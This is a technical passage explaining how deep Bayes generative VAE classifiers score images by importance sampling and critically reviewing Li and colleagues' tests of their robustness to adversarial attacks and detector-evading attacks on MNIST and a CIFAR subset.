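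A wrong label can lower the score in several ways. Suppose the image is a 7 and the candidate label is 1. If the encoder responds to the label and produces a $z$ typical of ones, the input decoder outputs a 1 and the reconstruction error is large. If the encoder produces a $z$ that reproduces the 7, the label decoder should give the label 1 a low probability. A $z$ that scores well under both decoders may exist, but in a good model it would lie where the prior density is low. The formula does not make these penalties equally important, and Tramèr and colleagues found that the label term accounts for nearly all of the separation between classes in the trained model.

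### Where the formula comes from

The quantity that the classifier needs for class $c$ is the joint probability of the image and the label,

$$p(x,y_c) = \int p(x,z,y_c)\,dz.$$

Importance sampling estimates such an integral from draws that come from some other, more convenient distribution. Here the convenient distribution is the encoder's. Delavande and Megdoud write out the derivation, which starts, like that of the ELBO, by multiplying and dividing by the encoder's density:

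$$p(x,y_c) = \int \frac{p(x,z,y_c)}{q(z|x,y_c)}\,q(z|x,y_c)\,dz = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x,y_c)}\big[w_c(z)\big], \qquad w_c(z) = \frac{p(x,z,y_c)}{q(z|x,y_c)}.$$

The ratio $w_c(z)$ is the importance weight of a draw. The average weight over $K$ draws estimates the expectation:

$$\hat{p}(x,y_c) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_c(z_c^k).$$

In GBZ the joint probability is $p(z)\,p(y|z)\,p(x|z)$, so the log of a weight is the sum of the four terms in step 4, up to a constant in the pixel likelihood that is the same for every class. The class score is $\log \hat{p}(x,y_c)$.

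The estimate $\hat{p}$ is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated draws equals $p(x,y_c)$ for any $K$, even $K = 1$. This holds even with a poor encoder, provided that it can produce every $z$ that contributes to $p(x,y_c)$, although the estimate will be noisy. The logarithm of $\hat{p}$ is biased downward, because an underestimate lowers the logarithm more than an equally large overestimate raises it. For example, an estimator that returns half the true value and one and a half times the true value equally often is right on average, but the errors in its logarithm are −0.69 and +0.41, which average −0.14.

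*Importance Weighting and Variational Inference* (2018) states the general rule. For any positive random quantity $R$ whose average is $p$,

$$\log p = \mathbb{E}[\log R] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p}{R}\right],$$

and by Jensen's inequality the last term is never negative. The class score is therefore too low on average for every finite $K$. Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, proved that the average score never falls as $K$ grows, and that it approaches the true log-probability if the weights are bounded.

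Burda and colleagues also show that large overestimates are rare. The chance that the score exceeds the true value by more than $b$ is at most $e^{-b}$, so an excess of 3 or more happens at most 5% of the time. Underestimates have no such limit. They consider an encoder that places only 20% of its draws in the region where the good explanations lie. Inference can still be accurate with enough draws, but if there are only ten, all of them miss the region with probability $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, and the score can then be too low by any amount.

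A Taylor expansion gives the size of the bias when the weights do not vary too much. *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (2022), which uses the same estimator to analyse signals from colliding black holes and similar sources, derives

$$\mathbb{E}[\log \hat{p}] \approx \log p - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{2K\,p^2}.$$

The bias thus shrinks in proportion to $1/K$, and Nowozin (2018), in *Debiasing Evidence Approximations*, found the same rate for VAEs. The random error of the score shrinks more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so with many draws it is much larger than the bias. The gravitational-wave paper therefore calls the bias negligible in practice.

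Whether ten draws are enough depends on how much the scores of individual draws differ. Suppose these scores follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The formula then gives a bias of about −0.09 at $K = 10$ and a random error of about 0.41. With a standard deviation of 2, the formula fails. It gives a bias of −2.7, but even a single draw has an average bias of only −2, and more draws cannot make it worse. The score then depends mainly on whether one of the ten draws happens to be unusually good.

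The softmax cancels any bias that is the same for every class, so only differences in bias between classes affect the prediction.

### A worked example

This invented example has two classes, A and B, and $K = 2$. The table gives the four terms for each draw. To compute the score, we subtract the reconstruction error and the cross-entropy, add the log prior, and subtract the log encoder density.

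| Draw | Reconstruction error | Label cross-entropy | Log prior | Log encoder density | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 6.0 | 0.5 | −5.0 | −1.5 | −10 |
| A, second | 7.6 | 0.9 | −5.2 | −1.7 | −12 |
| B, first | 6.4 | 1.3 | −4.9 | −1.6 | −11 |
| B, second | 6.2 | 1.2 | −5.2 | −1.6 | −11 |

The class scores are

$$\ell_A = \log\frac{e^{-10}+e^{-12}}{2} \approx -10.57, \qquad \ell_B = \log\frac{e^{-11}+e^{-11}}{2} = -11.$$

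The softmax of these two numbers gives A a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.43}) \approx 0.61$, and the classifier chooses A.

Now suppose that the classifier scores the same image again. The networks, the image and the encoder's outputs are unchanged, but the two fresh draws for A score −13 and −12, while those for B score −11 as before. The score for A is now

$$\ell_A = \log\frac{e^{-13}+e^{-12}}{2} \approx -12.38,$$

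and B wins with a probability of about 0.80. Nobody has touched the image. The first run happened to include a $z$ that explained the image well as an A, and the second run did not.

Pooling all four draws for A gives a score of −11.11, close to B's −11, and a probability for A of about 0.47. The single draw that scored −10 contributes about three quarters of that pooled average, so the estimate still depends heavily on one lucky value of $z$.

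Such reversals are more common when the margin between the classes is small. Suppose again that the scores of individual draws have a standard deviation of 1, and that the best class's true score exceeds the runner-up's by 1. With ten draws per class, the difference between the two estimated scores has a random error of about 0.59, and on a Gaussian approximation the classifier picks the wrong class about 4% of the time. With 100 draws per class, the error falls to 0.19 and reversals practically disappear. The noise in the released MNIST model is large enough that Tramèr and colleagues saw 5–10% errors when they repeatedly submitted the same clean test image.

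The noise also affects attacks. Differentiating the class score with respect to the pixels gives

$$\nabla_x \ell_c = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \tilde{w}_k\,\nabla_x s_c^k, \qquad \tilde{w}_k = \frac{e^{s_c^k}}{\sum_j e^{s_c^j}},$$

with the draws tied to the encoder's outputs by the reparameterisation trick. Burda and colleagues derive the same weighting for gradients with respect to the network's weights. In the first run of the example, the two draws for A have weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The attacker's gradient therefore mostly describes how to spoil one particular explanation of the image, and the next set of draws may contain a different one.

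### Training computes something different

During training, Li and colleagues maximise the ELBO, which for one labelled image is the average logarithm of a weight. At test time the classifier computes the logarithm of the average weight. The two agree only when $K = 1$. In the example, the average score of A's first two draws is −11, the same as B's, so a classifier that compared ELBO estimates would report a tie. A wins under the test-time formula because one good draw can make up for a bad one.

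An encoder that placed 20% of its draws on values of $z$ that explain the image well and 80% on values that explain it very badly would have a very low ELBO. With many draws, the test-time score would still come close to the true log-probability, because dividing by the encoder's density gives the good draws about five times the weight, which makes up for their rarity. ELBO training therefore pushes towards models in which a simple Gaussian closely covers the good values of $z$, rather than models that describe the images better but are harder to invert.

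Burda and colleagues measured the effect by training the same architecture on each objective, using black-and-white MNIST digits and a latent vector with 50 coordinates. Training on the ELBO gave an average log-likelihood of −86.76 per test image, and the model made real use of 19 coordinates. Training on the logarithm of the average of 50 weights gave −84.78, with 25 coordinates in use. Further training on the second objective improved the first model to −84.88, while further training on the ELBO made the second model worse. The difference therefore came mainly from the objective, not from a failure of the optimiser. They estimated all these likelihoods with 5,000 draws per image, 500 times as many as deep Bayes uses per class by default.

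A second mismatch concerns the labels. In training, the encoder receives each image only with its correct label, but at test time it receives the image with each of the ten labels, nine of them wrong. It has not been trained to propose good explanations of a 7 as a 1, so its proposals for wrong labels may be poor, which tends to lower those labels' scores. This error probably helps on clean images, because it widens the correct class's lead. It could hurt on attacked images, because a perturbation that worsens the encoder's proposals for the correct label lowers that label's score, even if the image is still just as probable a 7 under the model. A low class score can therefore mean that no good explanation exists, or only that the encoder did not propose one.

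Training also never compares the class scores. The joint log-probability splits into $\log p(x,y) = \log p(x) + \log p(y|x)$, and improving either term can raise the ELBO, but only the second term affects which label is predicted. An ordinary classifier trains on that term alone, and each training step lowers the scores of the wrong classes relative to the right one. In GBZ the label decoder has some of this effect because its ten output probabilities must sum to 1, but only at values of $z$ that the encoder produces for the correct label.

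### Scoring with GBY and GFY

GBY and GFY have no label decoder, so the cross-entropy term disappears from their scores. The label enters through a class-dependent distribution of the latent vector, $p(z|y)$, which takes the place of the fixed prior:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{GBY:}\quad s_c^k &= \log p(x|z_c^k) + \log p(z_c^k|y_c) + \log p_D(y_c) - \log q(z_c^k|x,y_c)\\
\text{GFY:}\quad s_c^k &= \log p(x|z_c^k,y_c) + \log p(z_c^k|y_c) + \log p_D(y_c) - \log q(z_c^k|x,y_c).
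\end{aligned}$$

Since $p(z|y)$ is one Gaussian per class, a table of ten means and ten spreads could replace its network after training. The class frequency $p_D(y_c)$ is nearly the same for all digits in MNIST, so it barely affects the result.

In GBY, a candidate label scores badly if the values of $z$ that reproduce the image are unusual for that class. Suppose that in one latent coordinate the sevens centre on 0 and the ones on 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. A draw at 0 then gives the label 1 a penalty of $3^2/2 = 4.5$ relative to the label 7. In GFY, the input decoder also receives the label. Given the label 1, it can generate a 1 in the style encoded in $z$, and if the image shows a 7, the reconstruction error measures the mismatch directly. Both models use the log-mean-exponential and the softmax exactly as GBZ does, and their scores have the same bias and noise.

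### What the squared error assumes

Li and colleagues use a squared-error loss for the pixels in every model that has an input decoder. The Gaussian likelihood of a VAE weights the squared error by $1/(2\sigma^2)$. The scoring loop that Tramèr and colleagues describe uses a weight of 1, which corresponds to $\sigma^2 = 1/2$, or a standard deviation of about 0.71. The loop omits the Gaussian's normalising constant, which is about −449 for an MNIST image at this standard deviation, but this doesn't change any prediction because the constant is the same for every class.

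Pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so a standard deviation of 0.71 assumes that almost any pixel value could be noise. A smaller standard deviation would give the reconstruction more weight relative to the other terms when classes are compared. At 0.71, one pixel that is white where it should be black lowers the log-probability by 1, the same effect as cutting the label decoder's probability to 37% of its value. At 0.1, the same pixel would lower it by 50.

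The squared error has a property that should help against attacks. Let $a$ and $b$ be the images that the decoder produces for two candidate labels, and hold them fixed. Then

$$\lVert x-b\rVert_2^2 - \lVert x-a\rVert_2^2 = 2\,x\cdot(a-b) + \text{constant},$$

so a perturbation $\delta$ changes the comparison only by $2\,\delta\cdot(a-b)$. Changes to pixels on which the two decoded images agree have no effect. Suppose that the input equals $a$, and that $a$ and $b$ differ by a full step from black to white on 60 pixels. The label that goes with $a$ leads by 60. An attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3 can reduce that lead by at most $2 \times 0.3 \times 60 = 36$, and reaching a tie takes a change of 0.5 on each of the 60 pixels, which puts the image halfway between the two digits. This is the geometrical argument for generative classifiers in its simplest form. It depends on $a$ and $b$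 staying where they are, and in a VAE a perturbation can also move them, because they depend on the encoder's response to the image.

The Gaussian also treats the errors at different pixels as independent and equally important. That is tolerable for a digit on a black background but poor for the textures of a photograph. For example, a 32 × 32 grey-level image might consist of vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternately black and white. A decoder that draws the stripes perfectly but one pixel too far left gets every pixel wrong, for a squared error of 1,024. A decoder that outputs plain mid-grey has an error of only 256, so the stripes' log-probability is 768 units higher under the blank grey output than under the shifted stripes.

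Li and colleagues accept that a per-pixel squared error may not suit natural images. In their ten-class CIFAR-10 experiments, they first pass the image through part of VGG16, a pretrained convolutional classifier, and then run the same scoring loop with the resulting features in place of $x$. The squared error then measures a distance between features, which earlier work they cite found to agree better with human judgements of similarity than per-pixel error does. The generative classifier now models features rather than pixels, so its robustness depends partly on VGG16.

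### The cost of a prediction

With $C$ classes and $K$ draws per class, GBZ needs $C$ encoder outputs and $C \times K$ runs of each decoder to label one image. On MNIST, this is 10 encoder outputs and 100 decoded images, whereas an ordinary classifier runs one network once. The label enters the encoder only after the convolutional layers, so those layers can run once per image and their output can be reused for all ten labels, which saves most of the encoder's computation.

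Decoding accounts for most of the remaining computation. Based on the layer sizes that Li and colleagues list, and assuming that convolutions preserve the image size before pooling, one pass through a network like the encoder takes about 27 million multiplications, and decoding one image takes about 8 million. A full GBZ prediction requires 100 decodings and so takes about 800 million multiplications, about 30 times as many as a comparable ordinary classifier. The decodings are independent, so a graphics processor can run them in parallel, and the running time increases less than the amount of arithmetic.

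The factor $C$ arises because the classifier evaluates how well each class explains the image. Li and colleagues also use ten random draws for their Bayesian neural network, a discriminative baseline that randomly switches off units. That network scores all classes in one pass, so it needs ten passes however many classes there are. For a dataset with 1,000 classes, GBZ at the default setting would need 10,000 decodings per image. Halving the random error of the scores takes four times as many draws.

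Attacks multiply the computation again. The PGD attack that Li and colleagues ran takes 40 steps, and each step scores the image under every class and differentiates the result. That makes 4,000 decodings per image, or 40 million for the 10,000 MNIST test images, before counting the gradient computations. Delavande and Megdoud could run the old code only on an ordinary processor, where they report that a single PGD attack took about five hours, so they limited their own tests to the one-step FGSM. Deep Bayes still needs less computation than the other original design, the classifier of Schott and colleagues, which searches for a good $z$ by optimisation. Li and colleagues point out that this search needs thousands of draws and tens of optimisation steps for every pair of image and label.

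## The first white-box tests and the rejection tests

Li and colleagues presented an early version of their experiments at a workshop in 2018 and the full study at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019. They ran white-box attacks on all seven VAE-based models and then tested whether a generative model's probabilities could be used to detect the adversarial images it had misclassified.

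### Tasks, attacks and measures

The experiments used MNIST with all ten digits and a two-class subset of CIFAR-10 (airplanes and frogs) with 2,000 test images. The models for the two-class task worked directly on pixels, while the later ten-class CIFAR-10 version used features from a pretrained network.

For comparison, Li and colleagues trained their Bayesian neural network, a convolutional classifier that switches off 30% of its units at random on every pass (dropout). It had twice as many channels as the VAE-based models, which gave it a slight advantage. They did not include an adversarially trained network.

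All the attacks were untargeted and came from CleverHans, a public library of attack code. FGSM, PGD and MIM used $L_\infty$ budgets from 0.1 to 0.5 on MNIST and from 0.01 to 0.2 on the CIFAR pair. PGD and MIM took 40 steps of size 0.01. The Carlini–Wagner attack used the $L_2$ norm.

The study reports three measures:

- the classifier's accuracy on attacked images
- the smallest budget at which an attack fools the classifier on a given image, averaged over images
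- the detection rate, which is the share of successful adversarial examples that a rejection test flags

### Accuracy on MNIST

The table gives accuracy in percent on the MNIST test set. "BNN" is the Bayesian neural network.

| Model | Clean | FGSM, 0.2 | PGD, 0.1 | PGD, 0.2 | PGD, 0.3 | MIM, 0.2 | MIM, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFZ | 98.6 | 74.5 | 86.7 | 37.7 | 7.7 | 40.4 | 9.0 |
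| GFY | 99.2 | 74.8 | 79.7 | 27.4 | 5.6 | 30.1 | 6.8 |
| GBZ | 97.5 | 80.3 | 85.1 | 57.4 | 32.5 | 27.4 | 5.6 |
| GBY | 98.7 | 76.4 | 86.7 | 35.9 | 9.0 | 22.9 | 1.5 |
| DFX | 99.1 | 14.8 | 47.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| DFZ | 99.1 | 19.0 | 49.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| DBX | 98.9 | 77.8 | 58.0 | 18.3 | 6.0 | 28.7 | 19.7 |
| BNN | 99.1 | 67.8 | 83.2 | 12.0 | 0.5 | 7.2 | 0.1 |

DFX and DFZ, in which a network maps pixels directly to the label, fail even under FGSM, a single-step attack. The four generative models do much better than these two at every budget up to 0.2. Under PGD at 0.2, the generative models also beat the Bayesian network and DBX, and GBZ does far better than the others.

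At the usual MNIST budget of 0.3, PGD reduces the accuracy of GFZ, GFY and GBY to below 10%. On a sample of 1,000 test images, accuracy was even lower, at 4.0% for GFZ, 2.3% for GFY, 7.4% for GBY and 29.7% for GBZ. Judged by PGD alone, only GBZ keeps much robustness at this budget.

MIM removes that advantage. At 0.3, GBZ's accuracy is about 5% under MIM and about 31% under PGD (the figures differ slightly between tables in the paper). Both attacks had the same budget and number of steps, so for at least a quarter of the test images, adversarial examples existed within the budget that PGD failed to find. DBX shows the opposite pattern, with 6.0% accuracy under PGD and 19.7% under MIM.

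An attacker can run both attacks and keep whichever works, so the lower of the two accuracies is the relevant one. At 0.3, it is between 1.5% and 7.7% for the generative models and 6.0% for DBX, a discriminative model.

### Accuracy on airplanes and frogs

The generative models had a much larger lead on the CIFAR pair, although they were less accurate on clean images.

| Model | Clean | PGD, 0.02 | PGD, 0.05 | PGD, 0.1 | MIM, 0.05 | MIM, 0.1 |
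|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFZ | 91.6 | 93.9 | 67.7 | 21.7 | 58.1 | 15.2 |
| GFY | 91.2 | 95.0 | 67.9 | 25.8 | 59.5 | 16.5 |
| GBZ | 89.4 | 93.7 | 83.9 | 67.4 | 71.5 | 40.4 |
| GBY | 90.7 | 92.9 | 67.3 | 25.7 | 56.5 | 14.6 |
| DFX | 95.7 | 35.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| DFZ | 94.9 | 36.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| DBX | 96.0 | 34.6 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 6.1 | 1.2 |
| BNN | 97.0 | 86.7 | 19.7 | 1.0 | 18.7 | 0.9 |

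A budget of 0.05 is about 13 of the 255 brightness steps, somewhat more than the usual 8. PGD at that budget reduces accuracy to between 67% and 84% for the four generative models, 20% for the Bayesian network, and less than 5% for the VAE-based discriminative models. At 0.1, three of the generative models have about 25% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes.

Some of these figures are higher than the accuracy on clean images. GBZ, for example, classifies 89.4% of clean images correctly, but 93.7% of images attacked with a budget of 0.02. An attack should not improve a classifier, so the attacked figures probably cover only images that the classifier labelled correctly beforehand. If so, GBZ's 83.9% corresponds to about 75% of all test images, and GFZ's 67.7% to about 62%. Their lead over the discriminative models is large either way.

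The average smallest perturbation needs more caution. Li and colleagues searched for the smallest successful perturbation only among the five tested budgets. When no attack fooled a classifier on an image, they recorded the largest budget plus 0.1. PGD's average for GBZ on the CIFAR pair is 0.20, against 0.11 for each of the other generative models. Nearly 53% of the images survived PGD at 0.2, the largest budget, so each counted as 0.3. Those images contribute about 0.16 of GBZ's 0.20. The average therefore mostly reflects how many images survived and gives little information about how much an attacker would have to change them.

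### The Carlini–Wagner attack and ambiguous digits

Li and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack with five values of a constant $c$, from 0.1 to 1,000. This constant sets how much misclassification matters relative to distortion, so a larger $c$ allows larger changes to the input.

On MNIST with $c = 10$, GBZ kept 81.5% accuracy under the attack, while the other generative models kept 29% to 33% and the discriminative models 14% to 30%. Fooling the generative models also required larger changes to the images, with a mean $L_2$ distance between 2.4 and 2.7, compared with 1.8 to 2.2 for the discriminative ones.

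Many of the attacked digits that fooled the generative classifiers were ambiguous to a human reader. Fours came to resemble nines, and ones resembled sevens or very thin threes and eights. Li and colleagues saw less of this ambiguity in the images that fooled discriminative models.

The geometrical argument for generative classifiers predicts this behaviour. If the attacker has to make a 4 look like a 9 to get the label 9, the classifier has arguably not made a mistake, but the image still counts as an error because accuracy is measured against the original label. The evidence is printed grids of digits, and the study reports no experiment in which people labelled them, so it is unclear what share of the errors are of this kind.

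GBZ's high accuracy under this attack is less convincing. With no fixed budget, an attacker who ignores distance can always succeed, for instance by replacing a 7 with a perfect 1. Accuracy should therefore fall close to zero when $c$ is large enough, but GBZ still had 66.6% at $c = 1{,}000$. For six of the eight classifiers, accuracy rose between $c = 100$ and $c = 1{,}000$, even though the larger $c$ gave the attack more freedom to distort the image. The optimiser must have failed on many images within its 1,000 iterations, so these accuracies partly reflect the limits of the search.

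On the CIFAR pair with $c = 10$, the generative models kept 77% to 89%, and the discriminative ones 26% to 39%.

### Checking for gradient masking

To check for gradient masking, Li and colleagues ran three attacks that never differentiate the defended classifier and compared them with the white-box attacks.

In two of the attacks, the attacker trains a substitute, an ordinary convolutional network, to imitate the classifier. The attacker then crafts adversarial examples on the substitute with PGD or MIM and submits them to the real classifier. In the grey-box version, the attacker trains the substitute on the classifier's probabilities for the training set, and the two networks agree on more than 99% of test images.

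In the black-box version, the attacker can only ask the classifier for labels. The attack begins with 2,000 images and repeats a cycle:

1. Query the classifier for the labels of all current images.
2. Train the substitute on these images and labels.
3. Make a shifted copy of each image by moving it along the gradient of the substitute's probability for its label.
4. Add the copies to the set, which doubles its size.

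By the sixth round the attacker has queried 64,000 images, and the substitute labels about 96% of MNIST test images correctly.

The third attack, SPSA, estimates the gradient from the class scores. It picks a random direction $v$, in which each pixel goes up or down, and compares the attack's loss $f$ at two nearby points:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{f(x+hv) - f(x-hv)}{2h}\,v.$$

Averaging over many directions gives a noisy estimate of the gradient. Li and colleagues used 2,000 samples per estimate, $h = 0.01$ and 100 steps.

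The table gives the percent accuracy on MNIST under each attack at a budget of 0.3. The SPSA figures come from the sample of 1,000 images.

| Attack | GFZ | GFY | GBZ | GBY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box PGD | 7.7 | 5.5 | 30.8 | 8.9 |
| White-box MIM | 9.0 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Grey-box PGD | 51.1 | 53.3 | 50.6 | 48.7 |
| Grey-box MIM | 43.0 | 46.6 | 40.9 | 40.1 |
| Black-box PGD | 61.9 | 56.4 | 66.8 | 68.5 |
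| Black-box MIM | 50.4 | 48.1 | 59.9 | 61.8 |
| SPSA | 68.2 | 55.9 | 79.0 | 71.0 |

White-box attacks are more effective than SPSA in every column and also on the CIFAR pair, where SPSA at 0.05 left all four models above 95% accuracy. Li and colleagues conclude that gradient masking is unlikely to explain the robustness of their generative classifiers.

The checks rule out the worst kind of masking, in which the gradient carries no useful information. They cannot show that the gradient attacks were close to the best possible, because a white-box attack with poor gradients can still beat a weak black-box attack. There are reasons to think these black-box attacks were weak.

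The substitutes were discriminative networks. Li and colleagues also took adversarial examples that had fooled one of their models and tried them on the others. PGD examples made for GFZ left the other generative models with 18% to 29% accuracy, while examples made for DFX left the four generative models with 61% to 67%. They conclude that generative and discriminative classifiers have very different decision boundaries. If so, attacking a convolutional substitute is a poor way to find a generative classifier's weaknesses, however well the two agree on clean images.

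GBZ's random draws cause a different problem for SPSA. Unless both queries use the same draws, the difference $f(x+hv) - f(x-hv)$ contains sampling noise, and dividing by $2h = 0.02$ multiplies that noise by 50. This noise can make an attack fail whether or not the classifier masks its gradients.

The transfer experiment also gives a reason to distrust white-box PGD's result on GBZ. Examples made for GFZ at a budget of 0.3 reduced GBZ's accuracy to 28.6%, about as low as PGD reduced it with full access to GBZ. By the reasoning behind the masking checks, an attack without GBZ's gradients should not come close to one that has them. The two figures cover slightly different images, because the transfer test used only examples that had fooled GFZ.

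Li and colleagues also report that MIM with a budget of 0.9 fooled DBX on every image, and they take this as evidence that masking does not explain DBX's resistance at smaller budgets. But an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can already turn every image solid grey, so success at 0.9 is a very weak test.

The step size also caused a problem at the largest budgets, because forty steps of 0.01 can move a pixel at most 0.4 from its starting value. For five of the eight classifiers, the MIM results at budgets of 0.4 and 0.5 are identical in every column of the appendix table, which suggests that the attack did not use the extra budget.

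### Accounting for the random draws

The main white-box attacks ignored the classifiers' random draws. An appendix reports a version of PGD that combines many draws, much as expectation over transformation does. For each of the $K$ sets of latent draws, the attacker builds a separate classifier $p_k(y|x)$ that uses one draw per class. PGD then looks for a perturbation $\eta$ that minimises the sum

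$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(y|x+\eta),$$

where $y$ is the correct label.

On MNIST at 0.2, this change cut GBZ's accuracy from 57.4% to 35.5% and GBY's from 35.9% to 22.0%, but DBX's only from 18.3% to 17%. Noise in the scores had therefore protected the generative models from the original attack, and had barely protected DBX. As a result, the original attack exaggerated the gap between the two kinds of model. GBZ led DBX by 39 points under the original attack and by about 18 points under the corrected one.

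Correcting for randomness had less effect on the CIFAR pair. At 0.1, GBZ fell from 67.4% to 57%, while GBY rose slightly, from 25.7% to 28.5%.

MIM without the correction reduced GBZ's accuracy on MNIST to 27.4% at 0.2, lower than the 35.5% under corrected PGD. The appendix reports the correction only for PGD, so the effect of combining it with momentum remains unknown.

### Three rejection tests

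Li and colleagues propose three rejection tests. Each compares an input with statistics from the training data, and if the input looks unusual, the classifier does not label it.

The marginal test rejects an image that is improbable under the model as a whole:

$$-\log p(x) > \delta.$$

A generative classifier computes $p(x)$ by summing $p(x,y_c)$ over the classes. The threshold $\delta$ is the mean of $-\log p(x)$ on the training images plus a chosen number of standard deviations.

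The logit test rejects an image that is improbable together with the label $F(x)$ that the classifier has given it:

$$-\log p(x,F(x)) > \delta_{F(x)}.$$

Each class has its own threshold.

The KL test uses only the final probabilities. For each class $c$, it stores the average probability vector $\bar{p}_c$ that the classifier gives to training images of that class. It rejects an input labelled $c$ if the divergence $D_{KL}(\bar{p}_c\,\|\,p(\cdot|x))$ is much larger than normal for that class.

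Suppose there are two classes and the average vector for the first is (0.98, 0.02). An image with probabilities (0.99, 0.01) has a divergence of 0.004. The divergence rises to 0.58 for a nearly undecided image with (0.51, 0.49), and to 0.18 for an extremely confident one with (0.999999, 0.000001). The test can therefore catch predictions that are either too uncertain or too certain. It doesn't require a model of the image, so it also works for the Bayesian network, DFX and DBX.

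Li and colleagues illustrate the tests with points on two rings. Suppose each ring is one class and the rings cross. A point far from both rings has a low $p(x)$, so the marginal test rejects it. If a separate classifier labels a point on the first ring as the second class, the marginal test accepts the point because its $p(x)$ is normal, but the logit test rejects it because its joint probability with the second label is low. A point where the rings cross is typical of both classes, so the marginal and logit tests accept it, but the KL test rejects it as ambiguous because its class probabilities are nearly equal.

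The second case cannot arise in quite this form when the generative model supplies the label itself. It picks the class with the highest joint probability, and with $C$ classes

$$\max_c p(x,y_c) \;\le\; p(x) \;\le\; C\,\max_c p(x,y_c).$$

For ten digits, $-\log p(x,F(x))$ is therefore at most $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ above $-\log p(x)$. The logit test gets most of its advantage from having a separate threshold for each class. If ones are easy to model and eights are hard, a single threshold loose enough to accept eights will also accept very unusual images of ones.

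Li and colleagues set each threshold so that the test rejects 5% of clean images. A test that rejected images at random would therefore have a detection rate of 5%.

### What the tests caught

On MNIST, the likelihood tests worked well against large perturbations. For GBZ under PGD, the logit test detected 52% of the successful adversarial examples at a budget of 0.1, 66% at 0.2, 92% at 0.3 and nearly all at 0.4. The marginal test detected fewer, from 34% at 0.1 to 84% at 0.3. For the other generative models, the logit test detected 95% to 99% at 0.3.

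Li and colleagues interpret this as support for the off-manifold conjecture. As the budget grows, the attack fools the classifier more often, but the images also become less probable under the model, so the attack does not find images that both fool the classifier and have a normal probability under it.

A system with a rejection test should be judged by the share of all images that the classifier gets wrong and the test accepts. For GBZ with the logit test, this share, calculated from the PGD figures, is about 7% at a budget of 0.1, 14% at 0.2 and 6% at 0.3. The middle budget is the most dangerous because the perturbation is large enough to fool the classifier but not yet large enough for the test to reject the image.

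The likelihood tests missed most of the Carlini–Wagner attack's successes. With $c = 10$, the marginal test detected 11% of the successes against GBZ and the logit test 26%. The KL test detected 91%, because the attack in its default setting stops once the wrong class barely leads. The two best classes then have almost equal scores, so the prediction looks undecided. An attacker can avoid this by raising the attack's confidence parameter, which Li and colleagues set to zero, so that the wrong class must have a clearer lead.

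The likelihood tests detected few attacks on the CIFAR pair. Under PGD at 0.05, the marginal test detected between 6% and 13% of the successful attacks on the generative models, and the logit test between 6% and 17%. For GFZ the rates were 5.6% and 6.0%, little better than random rejection. At 0.1, detection rates were still below 20% for all four models, although Li and colleagues could see the distortion in the images. They suspect that the squared error per pixel causes the low detection rates.

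### Attacking the classifier and the test together

All these detection rates come from attacks that ignored the tests. Li and colleagues also designed a PGD attack for someone who knows about the random draws and the rejection rule. It minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(y|x+\eta) + \lambda\,\max\big(0,\;\Phi(x+\eta,y)-\delta\big).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the quantity that the test compares with a threshold, such as $-\log p(x+\eta)$ in the marginal test. The second term is zero while the image passes the test and grows as $\Phi$ rises above the threshold. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much priority the attacker gives to avoiding detection.

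The table gives results against the logit test on MNIST at a budget of 0.2. Each value in the last columns is the share of images the classifier gets wrong multiplied by the share of those errors the test misses.

| Attack | GBZ accuracy | GBZ detection | GBY accuracy | GBY detection | Wrong and accepted, GBZ | Wrong and accepted, GBY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original PGD | 57.4% | 66.3% | 35.9% | 79.3% | 14% | 13% |
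| With sampling, $\lambda = 0$ | 35.5% | 90.7% | 22.0% | 91.9% | 6% | 6% |
| With sampling, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 44.6% | 69.9% | 52.0% | 66.9% | 17% | 16% |
| With sampling, $\lambda = 1$ | 71.2% | 22.4% | 71.2% | 22.4% | 22% | 22% |
| With sampling, $\lambda = 10$ | 90.5% | 11.5% | 93.3% | 17.2% | 8% | 6% |

As $\lambda$ grows, fewer successful attacks trigger the test, but fewer attacks succeed. Li and colleagues take this trade-off as evidence that the attack cannot fool the classifier and evade the test at the same time.

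The last columns do not support such a strong conclusion. At $\lambda = 1$, the attack defeats both on about 22% of images, more than three times the rate of the attack that ignores the test. This attack also uses the same $\lambda$ for every image. An attacker could try several values on each image and keep whichever works, which can only raise the success rate.

The attack was more effective against the marginal test. With $\lambda = 0.1$, GBZ's accuracy was 47.9% and the marginal test detected 36.5% of the successful attacks, so about a third of all images were both misclassified and accepted. The attack made no progress against the KL test, which still caught 91.5% of the successful attacks on GBZ, but the study reports only one value of $\lambda$ on MNIST for this test.

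The difference may come from the formula. Its second term uses the same $y$ as its first, where $y$ is the correct label. If the code for the logit test followed the formula literally, the second term rewarded images that are probable together with their correct label, while the first term penalised them. Some of the trade-off would then come from this conflict in the attack's design. The marginal test does not depend on a label, so it has no such conflict. The logit test examines the predicted label, and an attack on it should do the same.

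The attack evaded detection far more easily on the CIFAR pair. At a budget of 0.1 and with $\lambda = 1$, it reduced GBZ to 58.5% accuracy, with a logit detection rate of 7.8%. GBY fell to 29.2% accuracy with a detection rate of 1.8%, so about 70% of its images were both misclassified and undetected. The test rejects 5% of clean images, so it flagged GBY's adversarial images less often than clean ones.

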